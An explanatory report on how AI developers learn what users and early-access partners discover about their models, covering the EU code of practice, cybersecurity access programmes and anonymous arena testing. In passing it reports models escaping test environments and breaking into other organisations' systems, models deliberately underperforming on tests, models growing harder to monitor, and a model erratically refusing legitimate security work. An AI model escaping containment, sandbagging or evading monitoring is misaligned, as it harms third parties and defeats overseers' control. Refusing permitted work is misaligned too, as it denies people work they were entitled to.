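# How AI developers learn what users discover about their models' capabilities

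## What developers can learn from users and why they need to

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer written requests, known as prompts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models, test them and then release them to the public. A model's abilities emerge in training instead of being programmed line by line, so the developer has to find out by experiment what they are. Part of this experimenting happens after release, when the model is used by people whose jobs, tools and aims differ from those of the developer's staff. Some of them find abilities that nobody had tested for, prompts that make the model much better at a task, or ways to make it misbehave.

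Developers have good reason to learn what users discover about a model, because they choose its safeguards according to what they believe it can do. If they underestimate it, the safeguards will be too weak. They also sell the model, and customers often know best what it is good for. But developers do not automatically hear about these discoveries.

### Capabilities and elicitation

A capability is something a model can do when someone asks, prompts or equips it in the right way. A model may fail at a task when a user asks plainly but succeed when the user supplies a worked example, connects a web browser, or allows more computing time for the answer. These and other methods of bringing out a capability are called elicitation. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the elicitation method used. A poor score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find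 the right way to elicit it.

A famous elicitation technique came from researchers outside OpenAI, whose model it improved. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, at the University of Tokyo and Google, described it in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022). They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems. On one standard set of problems, this raised the share of right answers from 17.7% to 78.7% without any change to the model.

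It is hard for a developer to find all such things before release. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer wants to test a model with every combination of ten tools, in a hundred fields of work, with twenty styles of prompt. Ten tools allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so there are 1,024 × 100 × 20, or about two million, cases to test, and each needs several tasks to produce a meaningful score. Automated testing can cover a good part of these cases, but it helps less with tools that other companies will release next year, or with fields in which only a specialist could tell a brilliant answer from a plausible one.

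Samwald, Bengio and colleagues seem to have taken this for granted when they drafted the European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models. Their *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* asks developers to include open-ended testing that looks for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It also asks developers to use a safety margin when judging whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for tests that didn't bring out the model's full capabilities and for improvements in capability after the assessment.

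*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how much can depend on elicitation. A model crosses the template's danger threshold for hacking when, properly elicited, it can solve with 50% reliability challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the developer's testers get the model to 40%, and six months later a customer with better tools gets it to 55%. The model has crossed the threshold without being retrained, and a developer that doesn't hear of the customer's result will keep using safeguards meant for a weaker model. The template therefore includes monitoring after release to detect unexpected misuse or hazardous capabilities.

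### Four kinds of report

What users tell developers, or tell each other, comes in four kinds that are easy to run together:

- **A new ability:** the model can do something that its developer had not documented, such as reading a script that nobody had tested.
- **A technique that raises performance:** the developer knew of the ability, but a user has found a prompt, tool or procedure that makes the model much better at it.
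- **A safeguard failure:** the model does what its developer tried to prevent, for instance by giving instructions that it should have refused to give.
- **A loss of quality:** the model has become worse at something, or users believe that it has, often after an update.

A report of a new ability or technique is a capability finding. A report of a safeguard failure may also contain one. If a user talks a model out of a refusal and gets a recipe that the developer knew the model could write, the developer learns only that the refusal can be bypassed. If the user gets a working attack on a piece of software, and the developer had thought such attacks were beyond the model, the report also shows that the model is more capable than the developer believed. A developer who files that report only as a safeguard failure will fix the refusal but won't update its estimate of the model's hacking ability.

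Most of the published evidence on how developers learn from users concerns safeguard failures and losses of quality, so it bears only indirectly on capability findings. A channel (any route by which a finding can reach the developer) that carries complaints well may not carry discoveries well, because users have different motives for reporting them. A customer whose product has stopped working wants the developer to know at once, while one who has found a way to get twice as much out of the model has no such need and may want to keep it from competitors.

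### From a discovery to something the developer knows

Four things have to happen before a developer learns of a finding. First, the finding has to occur where the developer can see it, either in the developer's own systems or in public. The developer can't see work done with a copy of the model on the user's own machine, or conversations that a contract forbids the developer to store, unless the user posts the result. Second, a channel has to pick the finding out from ordinary use and bring it to a staff member. Third, that person has to recognise it as new. Fourth, someone has to confirm it, usually by reproducing it, because users mistake lucky answers for abilities and sometimes report things that never happened.

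The share of findings that the developer ends up learning is the product of four proportions, each taken among the findings that survived the step before:

learned share = visible × surfaced × recognised × confirmed

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users make 1,000 findings in a year, 600 of them where the developer can see them. The developer's channels bring 60 of those to staff, who recognise 30 as new and confirm 15. The developer has then learned 1.5% of what users found.

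Nearly all the findings in the example are lost, even though none of the four proportions is absurdly low except perhaps the second. Perfect confirmation would raise the total from 15 to 30, whereas surfacing half of the visible findings instead of a tenth would raise it to 75. The second estimate assumes that staff would recognise and confirm findings at the same rate while receiving five times as many reports, which is doubtful. No improvement inside the company would recover the 400 findings that occurred out of its sight.

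A channel's catch rate is the share of all users' findings that it brings to the developer. If a single channel surfaced the 60 findings in the example, its catch rate was 60 in 1,000, or 6%. Two channels may bring in the same finding, so adding their catch rates can overstate the combined rate. Two channels with rates of 6% and 5% together catch between 6% and 11% of findings.

Except in invented examples, nobody can directly calculate a catch rate, the share of users' findings that reach the developer. A developer can count the findings it receives, but it has no record of the rest. Some users don't know they have found anything, because someone who gets a remarkable answer may assume that the model could always do that. Findings are also hard to count, since ten prompts that exploit one underlying trick could be counted as ten findings or as one. Developers can estimate statistically what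 they have missed, but the estimates depend on assumptions about how reports overlap. So when a company announces that it received twice as many reports as last year, the reporting channel may have improved, the company may have more users, or the new model may have had more for users to discover.

### The European list of methods

The fullest official list of channels is in the same European code. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms such as those from AI-assisted cyberattacks or weapons. Following the code, which is voluntary, is one way to show that they do. Independent experts prepared it. It was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Measure 3.5 of its safety chapter gives eleven examples of how to do post-market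 monitoring, the European term for gathering information about a model after its release.

Four of the eleven depend on people choosing to tell the developer something: feedback from end users, reporting channels (including anonymous ones), forms for reporting serious incidents, and frequent dialogues with the people the model affects. They can work only when someone notices something and thinks it is worth reporting.

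Three other suggested methods involve people who deliberately test or study models. Developers can offer bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. They can use community-driven evaluations and public leaderboards, which let outsiders test and rank models. They can also support scientific study of the model together with universities, civil society, regulators or independent researchers.

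Developers can monitor public places without the finder's cooperation. The document's examples are software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media, which a developer can search for patterns of use.

The last three methods rely mainly on information the developer holds. The first is logging and analysing the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, as Anthropic does with Anthropic Insights (called Clio until 2026), its tool for summarising conversations in bulk. The second is collecting information about breaches of the usage rules and the incidents that result. The third is monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers.

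The chapter discusses early access for selected customers separately from the eleven, as a safety measure. A developer may open a model to vetted users first and widen access as monitoring results come in.

Signatories commit to "appropriate" monitoring that gathers information about the model's capabilities, propensities and effects. They also commit to take the eleven example methods into account, but they don't have to use any particular one. A company could consider a public leaderboard, decide against it and still comply. If the company sells products that contain the model, it must monitor the model in those products. The findings may require the company to reassess risk and update the report on the model that it files with the EU's AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these developers.

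Samwald and colleagues are much firmer about outside evaluators. Signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chains of thought, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. This last version matters for capability findings because a refusal can hide an ability from testers. The company may not train on the evaluators' work without permission. It also may not retaliate against them for publishing, so long as they follow certain rules, or delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases. The company does not have to give this access if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

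The measure also covers only systemic risk, so it is narrower than the list of methods might suggest. Signatories have not promised to learn about other capability findings, such as a teacher's discovery of a much better way to have a model mark essays.

### Practice and enforcement

It is hard to tell from outside how much of this companies do. Analysts at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices line up with the code and with a Californian law, but documents of this kind are a company's own description of itself. Uuk (2026),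 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports an open letter from three civil-society organisations, with members of the European Parliament and researchers among the co-signatories. The signatories argue that the most demanding duties across the regime rest on what providers declare, and that the EU should build the capacity to check.

The legal duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission nevertheless describes technical talks with providers as the "first tool of choice" and says it reserves its formal powers for cases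 where talks are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties. The office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models, so some findings may now reach the regulator before they reach the developer. In a speech on 14 October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The last item is close to the subject of Measure 3.5.

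The cases that have gone furthest concern incidents in developers' own tests, not discoveries by users. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their testing environments and broke into other organisations' systems, and the Commission has questioned both companies about it. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act, which exempts research, covers these incidents at all. According to Uuk, the Commission also asked a follow-up question relevant to monitoring in general, about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission had so far sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or January.

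## Early access for partners and specialists

Before developers release a model to everyone, they usually let some outsiders use it. Some are companies that want to build products on the model, and others are specialists the developer has asked to look for dangerous abilities. Their findings arrive while the developer can still change the model, strengthen its safeguards or delay the release.

### Choices in setting up a programme

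The developer must first decide whom to admit. Business customers bring real tasks and data, while specialists can recognise a remarkable or dangerous result that a layperson would miss. The developer can choose testers itself or take applications, as OpenAI did from safety researchers until January 2025. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited them to build tests for known or new capabilities with serious safety implications, or to demonstrate harms that widely used models could not yet cause.

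Testers who start early have longer to explore a model, but they may be using a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, which can differ a good deal from the finished product. This caused confusion over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explained the confusion in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some published tests had used an early checkpoint that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was nothing special. The version that Anthropic's partners received in April 2026 was much stronger.

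Refusals can hide a model's abilities, so testers can find more with a version that has no safeguards. That version is dangerous in the wrong hands, which limits how many people can have it. Testing it also doesn't show how well the safeguards will hold up after release.

The developer must also settle whether it may read the testers' prompts. Reading them can help it spot findings that the testers overlooked or didn't bother to report. Testers who work with secret code or dangerous biology may insist on zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs. The developer then learns only what the testers choose to tell it. Finally, the developer must settle what testers may publish and when.

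### The GPT-4 launch partners

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, several organisations had already been building on it. The best documented is Be My Eyes, a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The company tested GPT-4's ability to interpret images, which OpenAI did not release to the general public for another six months.

Be My Eyes employees began testing in early February, according to OpenAI's customer story *Be My Eyes*. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the image feature, says that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it between March and early August. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested 25,000 descriptions a day. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) reports over 19,000 testers.

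Users found good applications quickly. One used the model to get directions through a railway system from a map, and the company found that the model could pick out the important parts of a cluttered shopping page. OpenAI already knew that GPT-4 could interpret images, so these were new uses of a known ability. OpenAI reports them as anecdotes and gives no success rates.

The testers' complaints seem to have been more useful to OpenAI. They reported that the model made basic errors with great confidence, such as describing an item that wasn't on the menu. OpenAI made these errors rarer and less severe during the test, and testers noticed the model getting better at reading text.

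The testers also repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including those of people they met, people in social media posts, and themselves. OpenAI had restricted these descriptions because of privacy and bias concerns, and had trained the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people. After what OpenAI called "many impassioned comments", it began designing a way for the app to describe faces without naming anyone. The testers' requests had shown OpenAI how one of its safeguards limited them, rather than revealing a new capability.

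Stripe, a payments company, ran a more systematic search. OpenAI's *Stripe* (2023) describes how the company took 100 employees off their normal work to think of uses for GPT-4. They came up with 50, of which 15 were still strong candidates after vetting and testing. Tong's Reuters report from the time, *Fintech startup Stripe integrating OpenAI’s new GPT-4 AI*, gives a similar figure of 14 prototypes in development.

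One result from Stripe comes close to a capability finding. Stripe needs to know what its customers' businesses do, and had people read their websites to find out. When staff checked GPT-4's summaries by hand, they found cases where the model was right and the human reviewers had been wrong. OpenAI could hardly have made this comparison without Stripe's reviewers. But OpenAI published no error rates, and summarising was not a new capability, since Stripe had already used the older GPT-3 to summarise users' questions.

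The 35 uses that were dropped might have taught OpenAI just as much. Stripe's product lead said the team wanted to learn where language models "still struggle", but OpenAI describes only successes.

Duolingo, Khan Academy and Morgan Stanley were also launch partners. Duolingo used GPT-4 for language practice and to explain mistakes, Khan Academy built a tutor with it, and Morgan Stanley used it to answer its advisers' questions from the bank's own research. Explaining things, holding a conversation and answering questions from documents were already familiar uses of language models. The products show that GPT-4 did these things well enough to sell, which is some evidence of improved performance, but they don't show that the partners found an ability OpenAI had missed.

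OpenAI also learned from early users without relying on their reports. In 2023 it gave the image feature to over a thousand other testers for three months and analysed a sample of their traffic from July and August. A fifth of the sampled prompts asked for general explanations or descriptions of an image. On closer analysis, OpenAI also found requests for diagnoses and advice on medication, and it used the data to improve its tests and safeguards. It had set out to study three uses it already worried about: identifying people, medical advice, and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This kind of search works well for measuring how common a known use is, but it is less likely to find one that nobody has thought of.

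### External testing at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the separate arrangement it now has for outside specialists. Independent laboratories test early checkpoints with their own methods. For GPT-5, they looked at hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. Those working on cybersecurity and biology tested the model with and without its safeguards. Several organisations could also read its chains of thought, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI offers zero data retention "where needed".

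In a looser format, experts try the model on tasks from their own work. OpenAI gave biologists a version that answers any request, however harmful, and let them invent their own scenarios from start to finish. They then scored how much it would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. These experts are well placed to notice unexpected abilities because nobody has fixed the questions in advance. But OpenAI collects their views through structured surveys, and a survey about help for novices may give them nowhere to report other discoveries.

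Outsiders have also improved OpenAI's elicitation. To estimate what a malicious user could achieve with gpt-oss, a model anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible before releasing it. OpenAI had outside assessors review the method over several weeks rather than repeat the expensive experiment themselves. Their comments led OpenAI to change the final retraining procedure, and it recorded which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Few early-access programmes document so clearly how outside advice changed a test.

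### Trusted Access for Cyber

Early and special access has grown most in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask models for much the same help, such as finding weaknesses in a program and proving that those weaknesses are real. Developers therefore block many of these requests from the public and relax the limits for people they have vetted.

OpenAI began a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes identity checks, an invitation-only tier for the more permissive models, and $10 million in credits for defensive work. By April, OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

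The tiers differ mainly in which requests the model refuses. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an attack for a published software flaw. For a verified defender, the same model wrote and tested the attack but refused to run it against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was available to a smaller group, also ran it against a live target. OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber chiefly to be more permissive, not more capable. Vetted users can therefore discover abilities that the ordinary model has but most users never see.

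OpenAI also wants to see what these users do. It warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that access to the permissive models might come with limits on zero data retention. In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had seen sophisticated harnesses (software that organises a model's work, for instance by running many copies at once) draw ever stronger abilities out of existing models by using more computing time. It concluded that safeguards could not wait for a single future threshold. OpenAI didn't say who had built the harnesses, so it isn't clear whether it learned this from participants, its own staff or published work.

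In August OpenAI reorganised its access for defenders into two tiers under the name Daybreak, and added a more permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into high refusal rates. The latest model available through Daybreak is OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from November. OpenAI has said it uses partners' feedback to find out where it needs tighter tests or safeguards, but in its announcements it has written much more about what defenders can do with the models than about what it has learned from defenders.

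### What Project Glasswing's partners found

Anthropic went further in April 2026 and kept a whole model from the public. It gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits, according to the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in June, many from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

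Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, states that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a short summary of a Reuters report, puts the total at over 100,000 flaws between April and July.

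But these findings are about software, and Anthropic learns little more about the model from each additional flaw. Before the launch, it had already used the model to find thousands of flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system. It had also watched the model link several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine.

The partners added other kinds of findings to what Anthropic had announced. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is the fullest account. Anthropic had supplied the model without the extra safeguards of its public models, but the model still refused some legitimate requests, and did so erratically. It once declined to examine a project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment, although the code was the same. Cloudflare concluded that these spontaneous refusals were real but too inconsistent to serve as a safety barrier.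 This is a safeguard failure of a sort, and knowing about it helps a developer decide what a public version would need.

Cloudflare also found a technique that raised performance. The year before, its engineers had begun by asking an ordinary coding agent (a model that works through a task by itself) to look for flaws in a body of code. In a program of a hundred thousand lines, one such session usefully covered perhaps a tenth of a percent of the places where an attack was possible. The engineers got better results with a harness that ran about fifty agents at once, each looking for one type of flaw in one place. A separate agent tried to disprove every finding, and another checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Anthropic now gives qualifying customers its own harness, along with instructions that it and its partners wrote, so some of what partners learned has reached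 Anthropic.

At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. Although this is only one case, it fell outside the expected uses, because Anthropic's launch plans had focused on finding weaknesses in software and systems.

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported a false-positive rate of about 30% at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that was using Mythos Preview alongside two other models. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. Cloudflare considered its false-positive rate better than human testers'. The two companies had different code and set-ups, and the published figures don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap.

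In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Headlines had mixed up the two. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. These results support Anthropic's claim, made from the start, of a leap in exploit writing.

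The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners were also spending far more on looking for flaws, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Cloudflare's experience suggests this, since other models in its harness found "a fair number" of the same bugs but usually stopped short of a working attack. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

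I would be wrong to count this against the partners, who had set out to fix software and not to run a controlled experiment.

Reports from early-access partners and specialists show what the model can do when skilled people use it, but not how much of the result came from the model and how much from their extra effort.

### How the limits affect the catch rate

The number of testers matters most for rare discoveries. If each tester has a probability *p* of making a certain discovery, the chance that at least one of *n* testers makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one user in 10,000 would make the discovery, a group of 200, the size of the first Be My Eyes test, has about a 2% chance of making it, and a group of 16,000 has about an 80% chance. The calculation assumes that testers work independently and resemble later users. The discovery also still has to reach the developer.

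Careful selection can make up for having few testers. If each of fifty specialists has a 1% chance of making a particular discovery in their own field, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Their chance of making a discovery outside that field is close to zero. Fifty security teams, for example, are unlikely to discover a better way of marking essays. And the developer can only choose specialists for fields it has already thought of.

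A short test catches only what people find quickly. Cloudflare's engineers started with the obvious method and needed time to learn why it worked badly. If they had reported after a week, Anthropic would have heard about a weaker set-up and might have underestimated what a patient attacker could do.

Some newer forms of access leave little room for discovery. In August 2026 Anthropic began putting a successor, Claude Mythos 5, inside security products that return only a set result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this is safer because users can't steer the model towards an attack. They also can't try it on anything else, so the arrangement adds many users but probably few capability findings. Vetted specialists can still get direct access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification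 Program* (2026) describes three tiers that replaced the earlier programmes in October. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), the specialists accept closer monitoring in return. This should help Anthropic notice findings that they don't report.

Commercial interest probably distorts the public record more than it keeps discoveries from developers. A partner whose product depends on a model has strong reason to report its faults to the developer privately and praise it in public. Stripe, for example, was building on GPT-4 while OpenAI was paying Stripe to process its payments, Crowdfund Insider (2023) reported. Developers also quote partners selectively. In its May report, Anthropic quoted the security company XBOW's praise for Mythos Preview's "absolutely unprecedented precision". It left out XBOW's criticisms, which Axios had reported eight days earlier, that the model was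 less powerful at validating exploits and could be too literal and conservative. Commercial interest does keep discoveries from developers when a partner finds a technique that gives it a competitive advantage and keeps it secret.

Testers bound by confidentiality can still tell the developer what they find, and the terms may make companies more willing to do so. But confidentiality indirectly limits what the developer learns, because testers who can't compare notes will repeat each other's work and miss what they could have found by building on it. Glasswing's agreements originally included confidentiality terms at partners' request, an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters in a statement reprinted in ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. In May, Anthropic loosened the terms and told partners they could generally share findings, tools and code at their own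 discretion, teiss reported.

OpenAI's terms for outside testers are stricter. In the contract excerpts it has published, testers need its written approval before they publish, and the outputs of unreleased versions are confidential. One excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work on a released version without approval, and lifts most confidentiality after two years. But the most revealing tests use versions without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't release. Other developers' models may well have the abilities these tests find, but those developers will learn of the results only if OpenAI approves publication or the restriction expires.

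## Testing unnamed models on public comparison sites

Developers can also test an unreleased model with the public by putting it on a website under a code name. The best-known site is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Anyone can use it, so the developer gets far more testers but can't control who they are.

### How an arena turns votes into a rating

Arena calls each comparison a battle. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, the visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, declaring a draw or rejecting both. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't favour a company they like.

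Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that people also use to rank players in sports and online games. Each model has a rating R, and the chance that a visitor prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

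The number 400 is a convention that sets the size of a rating point. Suppose A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,200. The exponent is then −100/400 = −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so the probability that A wins is 1/1.56, or 64%. A computer finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without a direct battle, as long as a chain of other battles connects them.

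Ratings have a margin of error. If a model wins half of 1,000 battles against an opponent whose rating is known exactly, the 95% margin on its win rate is about 3 percentage points either way, or about 22 rating points. So 1,000 battles are enough to detect a big improvement, but not to distinguish two similar versions of a model.

### What the developer receives

Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena adds an unreleased model under a code name and keeps it in battles until its rating settles, which takes at least 1,000 votes, or until the developer withdraws it. Arena then sends the developer the results privately and removes the model from the site. It also shares conversations with the developer to help improve the model.

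Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer that runs its model on its own servers can collect every prompt Arena sends to the model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can request only 20% of the data from the model's battles.

Blind voting already keeps a company's reputation from influencing votes. A code name also keeps that reputation from influencing what people write about the model afterwards, and it lets the company drop a disappointing version without embarrassment. It can also be good publicity. 极客公园's *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an overview from a Chinese technology outlet, argues that developers abroad may ignore a model from a Chinese company they barely know but will try a free one with a mysterious name.

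### Two hidden models on Arena

In late April 2024, a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site without documentation. At first, visitors could choose it from a menu and talk to it. The programmer Simon Willison asked it who he was and who had spoken at a software conference over the years. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, Willison (2024) reported that it seemed to make up less and give more specific detail than earlier models, perhaps because it had more knowledge built in. He found its answers comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's and sometimes better.

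LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, took the model down within days because of "unexpectedly high traffic", according to a statement quoted by FavTutor (2024). ZDNET's *Is this mystery chatbot really GPT-4.5 in disguise?* reported that it soon returned as two variants, "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" and "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". Visitors could now meet them only by chance, in battles. Willison's *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI* (2024) explained that an error message on 7 May showed the model was running on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May, and its employee William Fedus confirmed that the company had tested a version as "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". *Before launching, GPT-4o broke records on chatbot leaderboard under a secret name* reported that this version had achieved the highest score yet recorded on the site.

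The image model "nano-banana" attracted similar attention in August 2025. Users praised its realistic pictures and its ability to change one part of an image precisely, according to a Particle.news summary, *Mystery ‘Nano-Banana’ Image Model Wows Testers as Google Guesses Intensify*. Gizmodo's *Mysterious Nano Banana Project Revealed to Be Google's Latest Image Editor* describes how one user changed the shirt worn by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a photo. On 26 August, Google confirmed that the model was its new Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini, adding powerful new AI image model* (2025) reports that Google also advertised this editing ability, saying the model could alter a photo while keeping the people and objects in it intact.

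OpenAI and Google both confirmed that the models were theirs, but neither credited users with a discovery in its announcement. Users had certainly noticed real strengths, though the companies may well have known about them already.

### Unnamed models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models, runs hidden tests without battles or votes. People use the unnamed model for their own work, usually for free. OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025) announced the first such model open to all its users, Quasar Alpha, on 3 April 2025. OpenRouter logged every prompt and answer for itself and the model's developer, and asked users for feedback in a chat group.

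Users soon worked out where the model came from. Roo Code's *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025) reports that OpenRouter spent 24 hours disguising error messages and identification codes that might reveal the developer. But users could still recognise how the model split text into tokens (the pieces of words it processes) and the format of its tool calls. On 14 April, OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed that this model and a second one had been tests of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

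Chinese companies have used the method heavily in 2026. Pony Alpha, which appeared on 6 February, was an early version of GLM-5 from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. It processed over 40 billion tokens on its first day and sometimes identified itself as GLM, according to *GLM-5* (2026), a blog post about the release. Hunter Alpha, which followed in March, turned out to be Xiaomi's. Some developers had thought it was DeepSeek's next model, though one who ran independent tests disagreed, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. In April, Elephant Alpha turned out to be from Ant Group. The same month, Alibaba tested its video model HappyHorse on another comparison site, where it reached first place before Alibaba said the model was its own.

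Ox Alpha, which appeared on 20 August, shows what users can and can't find out about a model in a few days. Constantin (2026) reported in *A free AI model is winning over developers* that Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, called it "very impressive". In one set of results that circulated among users, it solved about 8 out of 10 software tasks, more than several well-known models. But 极客公园 reported that a larger test by users put its success rate at about 63%. The two results are compatible, because a model that solves 63% of such tasks has about a 22% chance of solving at least 8 out of 10.

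Another user, Serafim Batzoglou, had to send the model 551 requests to get 87 answers he could score on a test of abstract reasoning. The rest included empty answers and errors, and he couldn't tell whether the model or its connection to OpenRouter had caused them. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) reported that Z.ai released Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash on 26 August.

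Hidden testing has continued since then. In October three image models called Aurora appeared briefly in OpenAI's developer interface and then in blind comparisons, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI testing new "Aurora" GPT-Image model on Arena* (2026). The article attributed the models to OpenAI on this basis and cited no confirmation from the company.

### The dispute over private testing

A developer that tests many versions of a model on Arena can release the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates scores, because the top scorer among many versions is likely to have been lucky. They examined two million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

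To count hidden models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the live site between January and March 2025, including the models' replies about their own identity. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images brings Meta's total to 43.

The size of the benefit is less clear. The paper's summary gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives it as about 50 points from testing 20. More variants should produce a larger gain, so the two figures can't both describe the same simulation. Even a gain of 50 points would be worthwhile, since a model with that lead would win 57% of battles against an otherwise equal model.

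The authors also experimented on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly replied that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but this also supports the authors' argument that luck can move a model several places.

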